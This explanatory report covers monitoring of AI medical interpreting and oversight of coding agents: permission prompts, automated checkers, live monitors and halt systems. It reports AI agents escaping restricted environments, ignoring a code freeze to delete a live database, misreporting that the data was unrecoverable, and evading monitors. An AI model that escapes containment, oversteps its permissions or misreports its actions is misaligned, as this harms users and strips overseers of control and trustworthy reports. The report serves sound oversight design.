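In *EviSI*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with professional interpreters' ratings of six commercial systems that translate speech between English and Chinese. Their own scoring method, also called EviSI, uses a language model to list the facts and statements in the original, check whether the translation conveys each one, and report errors. Ordinary code then turns the errors into a score out of 100.

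EviSI ranked the six systems in the same order as the interpreters for translations into Chinese, and agreed with them on the order of 11 of the 15 pairs for translations into English. It was much less reliable on individual outputs, where its correlation with the interpreters' ratings was 0.44 into Chinese and 0.43 into English. At those correlations, the scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. A hospital could use such a ranking to choose between products, but couldn't rely on the scores to decide which patients to call.

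Under the scoring formula, the total can also hide a dangerous error. A contradicted fact of the highest importance, which a wrong dose would presumably be, lowers the score by 12 points, but so do two incomplete expressions at six points each. The list of errors behind the score would help a reviewer more, because she could go straight to the contradicted facts. EviSI could also use a reference translation, which a clinic wouldn't have, and it evaluates only text, so it cannot assess pronunciation.

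Finding individual errors is harder than ranking systems. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured how well four language models and human annotators agreed on errors in written translations. On one test set, the errors marked by two humans overlapped with an F1 score of 0.51, while the models scored between 0.39 and 0.44 against humans. For omissions, the humans scored 0.36, the best model 0.30 and the other three between 0.06 and 0.15. This is worrying for a clinic, because a doctor reading the English translation cannot see that something was left out.

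Neither humans nor models agreed well on which passages had no errors, with F1 scores of 0.15 or less. The passages were long and even trivial errors counted, so agreement might be better on a short instruction about tablets. Newer models may also do better than the four in the study.

Other results are more favourable. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a language model's ratings of written translations correlated with native speakers' ratings at above 0.86 for French and Indonesian, and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. But a high correlation can come from a few terrible translations that any method would notice. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of ancient Greek medical texts, found that automatic scores tracked expert judgement when quality varied widely but could not distinguish between good translations.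 A monitor has the same difficulty with an app that is right most of the time, because it must find a few bad sentences among many that look equally good.

A judge for clinical use should consider the consequences of an error. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, built such a judge for English speech recognition. A recogniser that turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding" gets only one word wrong but reverses the meaning. Two clinicians compared what patients had said with what the recogniser produced, and rated how far each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. In 50 test cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the judge, matched the clinicians' agreed rating 90% of the time. Individually, one clinician matched it 94% of the time and the other 80%.

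The clinicians set the agreed ratings together, which probably inflates their own scores, and 50 cases is a small test. This judge is hard to use for monitoring mainly because it also needs a correct transcript, which people had written or corrected by hand. A clinic has only the recording and the recogniser's transcript.

### Whether a score can measure interpreting at all

*What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) argues that automatic metrics alone are not viable measures of interpreting quality. A metric compares the interpreter's words with the speaker's, but interpreting succeeds if it achieves its purpose in a particular situation. The paper cites two studies of church interpreters who added connecting words. One treated the additions as an aid to understanding, and the other counted them as errors. The paper accepts that metrics can help compare automated systems or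 form part of a broader assessment.

The argument is convincing for overall quality. An interpreter who stops to clear up an ambiguity adds words that the doctor never said, and a strict comparison would penalise her. The argument is weaker for a wrong dose, which is an error in any context. The critique also suggests a useful check, in which a nurse phones some patients, with a human interpreter on the line, and asks how they are taking their medicine. This would test whether the consultation achieved its purpose, and would find misunderstandings that a comparison of transcripts would miss.

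### A checker that makes the same mistakes

A second model adds little protection if it misinterprets the same sentences as the first. Suppose the interpreting model translates "hold the tablets" as "keep taking them" instead of "stop taking them". A checker that interprets "hold" the same way will find no mismatch between the English and the Spanish.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models shared errors on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. These were not translation questions, so the 60% figure does not apply directly to translation, but the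 results suggest that a more accurate checker may not be more independent of the model it checks.

Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

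where *ρ* is the average correlation. For ten judges this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. However many judges a hospital added, the result could never exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

*M-GATE* (2026) tested whether three judges from different companies favoured translations by their own company's models, and found only a slight effect, mostly in Google's judge. But it compared each judge with the average of the other two, so the test would not reveal an error that all three overlooked. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that models favoured their own output more in languages with little training data, where interpreting software also tends to be worst.

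*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the same model family can give high scores to errors that the whole family fails to recognise. A clinic should therefore choose a checker from a different family and, if possible, have it work from the original audio with a different speech recogniser. Bilingual reviewers should also listen to some of the consultations the checker passed, because the errors it misses would otherwise go unnoticed.

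Those reviews also make it possible to correct the checker's count. If it flags a share *q* of consultations, catches a share *s* of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the true share of harmful consultations is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the checker flags 12% of consultations, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Then *p*, the share of consultations that are harmful, is (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 3%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 11%, *p* falls to 1.4%, and at 12% it falls to zero. When harmful errors are rare, the clinic has to know the checker's false-alarm rate precisely. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more elaborate correction that allows the judge's reliability to vary between groups of outputs. This would be useful for a checker that is good in Spanish and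 poor in Burmese.

### How long random review takes

If a share *p* of consultations contain a harmful error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/*n* after *n* clean reviews. A clinic that has reviewed 300 consultations without finding a harmful error can rule out rates above about 1%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 clean reviews.

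Suppose a hospital uses the software in 500 consultations a day, 1% of which contain a harmful error, and a reviewer checks ten at random each day. The chance of finding at least one error on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer must check about 300 consultations, which takes 30 days. By then, about 150 consultations will have contained a harmful error. On average, the reviewer finds the first error after ten days and about 50 harmful consultations, but a hospital planning for safety has to allow for a longer wait.

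Random review finds harmful errors much faster when the software is bad. At the rate of 2% per utterance used earlier, 64% of 50-utterance consultations would contain a harmful error, and the reviewer would almost certainly find one on the first day. Random review is slow, however, to reveal the occasional dangerous error in fairly good software.

These calculations assume that the reviewer notices every harmful error. If she notices 80%, the 30 days become about 37. They also assume that the software stays the same, but a supplier's update can change how it translates, so 300 clean reviews of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. Briva-Iglesias recommends version control, continuous evaluation and separate results for each language. Separate results require more reviews, because 300 clean consultations in Spanish provide no bound on the error rate in Burmese.

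Careful review is also tiring. The last scenario in the LingualAI trial had few raters, which Singh and colleagues attribute to fatigue and the time required. Just listening to ten 20-minute consultations would take a reviewer more than three hours.

A narrow question may help reviewers agree more closely than the clinicians in that trial did. In the Google Translate study, Feinberg and colleagues had two researchers classify passages as correct, partially wrong or totally wrong, using written definitions and examples. On 20 passages that both coded, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.85. Only one clinician judged clinical significance, so the study does not show whether clinicians would agree on that.

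### Reviewing risky conversations first

The hospital can find errors sooner by checking the consultations where they are most likely. Suppose 100 of the 500 daily consultations involve a change of medicine or a less common language, and these contain four of the five daily errors. The error rate in this group is 4%, so a reviewer who checks ten consultations a day, all from this group, needs about 74 reviews for a 95% chance of finding an error. That takes just over a week, by which time about 37 consultations have gone wrong instead of 150.

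The results are then biased. A manager who sees errors in 4% of reviewed consultations might conclude that the software is four times as dangerous as it is. The reviewer also learns nothing about the other 400 consultations, where one patient a day still hears a harmful error. The hospital can correct for this by sampling both groups and weighting each group's error rate by its share of consultations: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%.

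If the reviewer takes eight of her ten daily consultations from the risky group and two from the rest, she has a 95% chance of finding an error within about nine days, which is only slightly slower. But after a month she has reviewed just 60 of the ordinary consultations. Even if none of those 60 contained an error, the error rate across all ordinary consultations could still be as high as 5%.

If the hospital identifies risky consultations by searching the English transcripts for words such as "chest pain", it will miss those in which the software left the words out. Prescriptions, appointment types and the patient's recorded language are better guides because they do not depend on the translation. Consultations in rare languages are also hard to review, since a hospital that couldn't find a Khmu interpreter for the consultation is unlikely to find a Khmu speaker to review it.

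To find patients to call back, the hospital could have a program check every consultation and a person review what it flags. Suppose the program catches four of the five harmful consultations each day and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The reviewer has about 54 flags to check. If each takes two minutes, she finishes in under two hours and finds four patients to call. Reviewing ten random consultations a day would find about one such patient every ten days.

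That would be a large improvement, but the program would have to raise very few false alarms. If it checked 50 utterances in each consultation, it could wrongly flag only about one utterance in 500 to keep the share of harmless consultations with a flag to 10%. In the experiment with physicians and discharge instructions, the quality labels flagged more than a third of the harmless sentences.

### Errors that nobody reports

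Hospitals also rely on staff to report mistakes. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972. In August 2026, it extended its reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Clinicians can report an error confidentially and for free, even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate, tell the person who reported it what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard.

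Such a network can find patterns that no single hospital would notice. If an app mistranslates one drug name, each hospital may see a single odd case, but ECRI could see several from different states. But the reports cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or how many conversations took place.

ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, about AI tools in general. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Knowing about errors is part of most respondents' jobs, yet about a third could not tell whether they had seen one. A doctor listening to a translation from Burmese has even less chance of recognizing an error.

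An interpretation error can be reported only if someone notices it, and usually neither the doctor nor the patient can. When a patient takes the wrong dose, the doctor may think the patient ignored the instructions, while the patient may think he followed them. A human interpreter, as the one person in the room who understands both sides, might recognise the misunderstanding. *Cancer care disparities among patients with limited English proficiency* recommends training interpreters, along with other staff, to report safety events and near misses. Replacing interpreters with software removes this source of reports.

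Patients may also have little reason to complain. Kokorelias and colleagues note that patients often find even imperfect AI interpretation reassuring, while clinicians worry about errors. Patients who want to report a problem need a form they can read. The US Food and Drug Administration offers reporting tools in Spanish, but these don't help someone who reads only Vietnamese.

Even when staff know something went wrong, they may not connect it with language. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* describes a Dutch hospital study in which 30% of patients who reported poor Dutch had no language barrier noted in their records. An investigator reading such a record would have no reason to suspect a mistranslation.

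Incident reporting also has general weaknesses. In *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) analysed 400 incident reports from a British maternity service and interviewed 14 clinicians. Communication problems appeared in 26% of the reports, but clinicians under-reported near misses, and complicated forms and limited feedback discouraged reporting. A hospital should therefore not treat a lack of reports about its interpreting software as evidence that the software is safe. If staff and patients reported one harmful error in a hundred, the hospital with five errors a day would receive a report about every 20 days.

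### The privacy cost of recording

Nearly every kind of review depends on a record of the conversation. In the Kansas car search case, the court had no record of the trooper's questions. Singh and colleagues describe how LingualAI can store recorded conversations linked to each patient, which would let a reviewer find the patient affected by an error. Storing these conversations also creates a collection of recordings in which people describe their illnesses, families and fears.

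Patients may say less if they know the app is recording. Someone worried about his immigration status or a violent partner could leave out something the doctor needs to know, and monitoring would then make the consultation worse. The clinic should therefore ask permission, but if the software translates the request, the patient may not understand what he is agreeing to. Playing a professional translation recorded in advance would avoid that problem.

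Using an independent checker can conflict with privacy, because a checker from another company may mean sending that company the conversation too. CISA warns emergency centres that outside providers may process data from AI systems, and advises the centres to encrypt the data and restrict access to people who need it. A hospital could reduce the exposure by running the checker on its own computers, though the best models may not be available that way.

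Keeping recordings for a shorter time also reduces the risk. To call patients back, a clinic needs every recording, but perhaps only for a few days. It could then delete all except those with suspected errors and a random sample for estimating the error rate. If an injury is discovered months later, the recording will usually be gone, so the clinic must decide how much of that evidence it is willing to lose.

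Removing names protects patients less when few people nearby speak their language. If only a few families in a town speak Khmu, a reviewer who speaks it may recognise a patient's voice. The reviewer could even be the local interpreter from whom the patient hoped to keep his illness by using the software. Using a reviewer in another region would lower that risk.

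## How are AI agents overseen when they act faster than people can review?

The software that runs an AI agent normally logs every action the agent takes, so it is fairly easy to find out afterwards what the agent did. But the agent may have taken a hundred actions before anyone looks at the log, and some actions, such as deleting a customer's records, do harm at once.

### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop's checkout page is failing. A language model proposes an action, such as a command that searches the code for "checkout". The software around the model runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes another action, perhaps opening one of the files the search found. The loop continues until the model outputs a question or a message that it has finished, or until someone interrupts it.

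Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions of this kind from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. The sessions contain 2 million actions in response to 229,000 requests, or about nine actions per request and 110 per session. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (the work between a request and the next stop) lasted about 20 seconds. A developer who spent 15 seconds checking each action would need nearly half an hour per session.

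Software can run an agent's command almost as soon as the agent proposes it, but it can also hold the command until a check is complete. An agent can wait for the check, whereas holding back every sentence in a medical consultation would leave the doctor and patient sitting in silence. Checking commands before they run is therefore practical if the checker is fast enough and good enough to justify the delay.

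Oversight can sit at four points in the loop:

| Point | What the overseer sees | Time needed | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request to the user, before the action | The proposed command | Seconds if the user is watching, hours if not | The user approves out of habit |
| Automated checker, before the action | In Claude Code, the user's messages and the agent's actions | About three seconds | The checker mistakes a vague request for permission |
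| Live monitor, during the run | The whole run so far | At OpenAI, up to an hour for an alert and a human decision | The harm comes first, or the halt fails |
| Review of the logs, afterwards | Everything the software recorded | Hours to weeks | The harm has already happened |

### Asking the user's permission

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A plan is much easier to judge than a single command out of context, because users can compare the agent's proposed actions with what they wanted.

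Anthropic also tested reviewers directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

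The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace permission requests as the default. Even so, the catch rate was so low that real developers could do much better and still miss most dangerous commands.

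Many users skip some or all approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a certain kind of command. For those users, a rule that a human must approve every action is not followed in practice.

### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users tend to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

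That is plausible, since nobody can interrupt an agent they are not watching. But few of the interruptions seem to have concerned danger. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. Watching also becomes less realistic as runs get longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

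People also supervise complex work less closely. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

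### When the agent asks

An agent can also limit itself by stopping to ask a question. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic JS. The most common reason it stopped, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

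Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. In the sessions they studied, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. The developers in their sample had chosen to publish their logs and may work differently from other users, and the two studies may have counted different kinds of stops. Neither study shows whether the agent asked at the right moments. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test one may empty it without asking.

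Users in the SWE-chat sessions did most of their checking after the agent had stopped. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Checking afterwards suits code, because a bad draft usually harms nobody until someone uses it, but it doesn't suit commands that delete files or send messages, which can do harm as soon as they run.

### Automated approval

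In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In the original design, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read or search go ahead without a check, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. The second model checks the rest, including most commands, web requests and anything outside the project.

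The checker works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it at greater length before deciding. The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It also does not see the results of earlier actions, because these could include web pages or files containing hostile instructions.

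When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide. If no user is available, it ends the run.

Anthropic first tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of them. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. A false alarm is also less disruptive here than in a clinic, where the doctor has to stop and rephrase. The agent usually finds another way without involving anyone.

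The second stage also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic had collected 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted, and the full system missed 17% of them, presumably nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the user hadn't asked for. The trooper in Kansas made a similar mistake about consent to the car search.

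### People and the checker on the same commands

Anthropic also ran the checker on the dangerous commands from its experiment with testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), compared with the testers' 143. Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the checker allowed. The complete results follow from these figures:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
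|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the checker and the tester to approve each command would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only six of the 116 (5%) that it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. The testers and the checker tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked more innocent than others. A human who reviews everything after the checker therefore catches fewer additional commands than the separate error rates suggest, at least if the human is as inattentive as these testers.

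When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to systems that customers use.

Evidence from real use also favours the checker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less clear because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

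A case at Anthropic shows why it helps to check an agent's actions before they run. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A checker flagged the commands before they ran. A monitor that took even a minute to react might have been too late to prevent the damage.

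### Ambiguous instructions

An independent test of auto mode produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test covered 253 actions in 128 scenarios. The checker missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of the other 111 (20%).

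Part of the reason is that the checker never examined some of the actions. It missed 64 of those it did examine, or 70%. The other 51 misses were actions that auto mode allows without a check, such as edits to project files. These edits can be harmful because a file can contain the settings of a live system.

These are the main published results on how often the checker misses something:

| Test | What the checker had to block | Missed |
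|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tests | 52 real actions that went beyond what employees wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic's first tests | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's experiment with testers | A clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 11% |
| Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |
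| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 142 actions that exceeded ambiguous instructions | 81% |

The rates differ mainly because the tests differ. Sending passwords to a stranger is wrong whatever the user said, so the checker can recognise it from the command alone. But if a user asks an agent to delete "the old ones", whether deleting a group of files is wrong depends on what the user meant. Today's rates may be lower, because Anthropic has improved the checker since its first tests and the independent test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer current. Even so, an organisation whose staff give short, vague instructions should not expect the rates from Anthropic's own tests.

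### Trying the action out first

Reading a command may not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that the user had explicitly requested and auto mode allowed. One ran a tool that copied a project to a test location but also replaced a source code file with a comment. The other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables.

The paper's alternative is to run each command in an isolated copy of the system and give the checker a short report of what changed. In the second case, the checker blocked the command because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update the user needed.

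With the trial run, the median approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same checker took without it, and the cost per task rose only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. A doctor in a consultation has no equivalent way to test a sentence before saying it to the patient. Even for agents, a trial run in an isolated copy can show that a file would disappear, but not how a customer would react to an email.

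### Monitoring the whole run

A checker that judges one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps. OpenAI found this when it gave staff limited access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a run in which each step could look acceptable although nobody would have approved the outcome.

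In another run, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment, found one and posted the results publicly.

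OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. A leak can therefore become irreversible within minutes, even when the company can delete the original. OpenAI had a better chance to act in the hour before the post, when a monitor that noticed the repeated attempts could have stopped the run before anything left the company.

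OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it happens. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were low in severity, but it gives no numbers.

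The company judged severity itself. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to stop on one machine, and this did no harm only because the command happened to time out before it took effect.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a broader system that also covers training runs. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence as a whole. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble.

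If OpenAI's system finds a probable breach of a critical security limit, it pages staff on the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In Copenhagen, by contrast, dispatchers could carry on after a cardiac arrest alert unless it convinced them.

The stricter rule is easier to justify because a pause wastes some of OpenAI's computing time, whereas an unnecessary ambulance may be unavailable for another emergency. Monitoring still takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. The alert and the decision could together take an hour, in which an agent acting every five seconds would perform 720 actions.

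Agents sometimes evade monitoring. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. An agent may also behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with the agent. By his account, he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that erased records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but the restoration worked when he tried it.

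Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The model read it, but nothing in the software stopped the model from running the command. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) similarly says that organisations that put their standards in a file for the agent to read have "documented an intention", but that enforcing it takes permission settings and other technical limits.

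Requiring the agent to ask permission would probably have stopped the deletion. Many users approve such requests out of habit, but Lemkin had forbidden all changes, so any request to change the database would have been a warning, and he could have refused it without understanding the command.

An automated checker would also have had a good chance of catching the command. Auto mode's misses came mostly from cases where the user's permission was vague, and here the user had clearly refused permission. A trial run on a copy would have given more evidence, since the accident resembles the database update that deleted three tables. But the checker would have needed the authority to block the command and the ability to keep track of the freeze throughout a long conversation.

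A live monitor would probably have been too slow to stop the command, which can finish in seconds. It might have helped earlier, because Lemkin had already complained that the agent was ignoring instructions and inventing data. A monitor that treated those complaints as warning signs could have paused the agent or removed its access to the live database.

Reviewing the log could only establish what had happened, but that was still useful because the agent's own account was unreliable. Its claim that Lemkin could not recover the data was false, and a user who believed it might have given up. Lemkin's posts also quoted the agent's explanation that it had panicked, but a language model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and the log of commands is much better evidence. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate the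 databases agents use for development from the live ones.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A more serious failure at OpenAI shows that detecting a problem does not stop it. On 20 September 2026, a research model in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. Instead, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

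Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

OpenAI had a safety case for the run, a structured argument that it was safe to continue. The company said the argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection was of little use without a working way to stop the run.

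OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a leading model.

OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. If that system had existed in September and someone had given the order as soon as the alert appeared, the model would have stopped after about 16 minutes instead of 2 hours and 45 minutes. Detection would have taken nearly all of that time, so an even faster halt would hardly help. If staff had taken their full 30 minutes to investigate the alert, the run would have lasted about 46 minutes.

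On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems.

### How agents differ from interpreters

An agent's actions build on one another more than an interpreting app's sentences do. If the app mistranslates a remark about the weather, its next sentence about the tablets may still be right. But if an agent wrongly concludes at its third step that a database is only a test copy, every later step may be sensible on that assumption, and someone who reviews only the fortieth will then find nothing wrong with it. Reviewers therefore need to see the earlier steps too, which is another reason to use monitors that read the whole run.

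One fault can also spread quickly. A single run of Claude Code can delegate work to as many as a thousand copies of itself, according to the handbook. If they all receive the same ambiguous instruction, they may all misunderstand it, whereas in a group of a thousand people who each had an independent 0.1% chance of misunderstanding it, about one would. If each copy acted every five seconds, they would take about 7,000 actions in the 35 seconds that OpenAI's halt can take. But a central halt can stop every copy at once, and correcting the shared instruction corrects it for all of them.

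A patient who hears nonsense may frown or ask the doctor to repeat the question, but a database will carry out a valid command to delete everything and report success. Error messages and failed tests can make an agent reconsider, but they respond to commands that don't work, and the most dangerous command may be one that runs without error on the wrong target.

Reviewing an agent's work is easier in other ways. The log contains the exact text of each command, so the reviewer does not have to deal with accents, background noise or a speech recogniser's mistakes. She may also need only one language. But even a complete log of commands doesn't show all their effects. In the first example from *Shall We Approve?*, the log would have shown only that the agent ran the requested tool, not that the tool had replaced the source code. Logs are also long. In the paper's tests, the median raw record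 of a command's activity was 62.5 kilobytes, compared with 0.9 kilobytes for the report of its effects.

Machines can also test much of what agents produce. A programmer can run new code and see whether a checkout page works, without relying on the agent's description. Baumann and colleagues used an automatic scanner to look for security weaknesses in code developers added to their projects. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per thousand lines when agents had written almost all the code and 0.12 when people had written all of it. No comparable scanner can reliably find the wrong doses in a day's medical consultations.

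However, a test finds only the faults its author thought to look for, and the scanner can miss weaknesses or flag harmless code. Testing is also easiest in software, which accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's study. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. An agent can draft a contract with no spelling mistakes and every required heading, but a lawyer may still have to read all of it to find a clause that gives away too much.

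## How can harm be limited when review comes only afterwards?

OpenAI's new halt system can stop an agent within 35 seconds, but an agent can delete a database in less than one second. When an agent acts too quickly for people to review each action first, its operators can still limit the damage by slowing it down, restricting what it can do, or holding its most dangerous actions until someone has had time to check them.

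### A bound on the loss

Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds, and one morning the agent starts refunding people who are owed nothing. The most the shop can lose is

worst loss = *a* × *t* × *L*

Here *a* is the number of actions per minute, *t* is the number of minutes until someone or something stops the agent, and *L* is the largest loss from a single action. If the agent issues 20 refunds a minute, each up to $200, and runs for 30 minutes before anyone stops it, the shop can lose 20 × 30 × $200 = $120,000.

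| Safeguard | What it reduces | Worst loss with this safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of two refunds a minute | *a* | $12,000 |
| Automatic halt within one minute | *t* | $4,000 |
| Maximum refund of $50, or permission for small refunds only | *L* | $30,000 |
| Undo that recovers 80% of each payment | *L*, after the event | $24,000 |
| 20-minute hold before each payment | The minutes in which money leaves | $40,000 |
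| No agent for foreign orders, if the errors occur there | *a*, for those orders | $0 on those orders |

Because the factors multiply, modest limits work well together. The cap, the halt and the $50 maximum would reduce the worst loss to 2 × 1 × $50 = $100.

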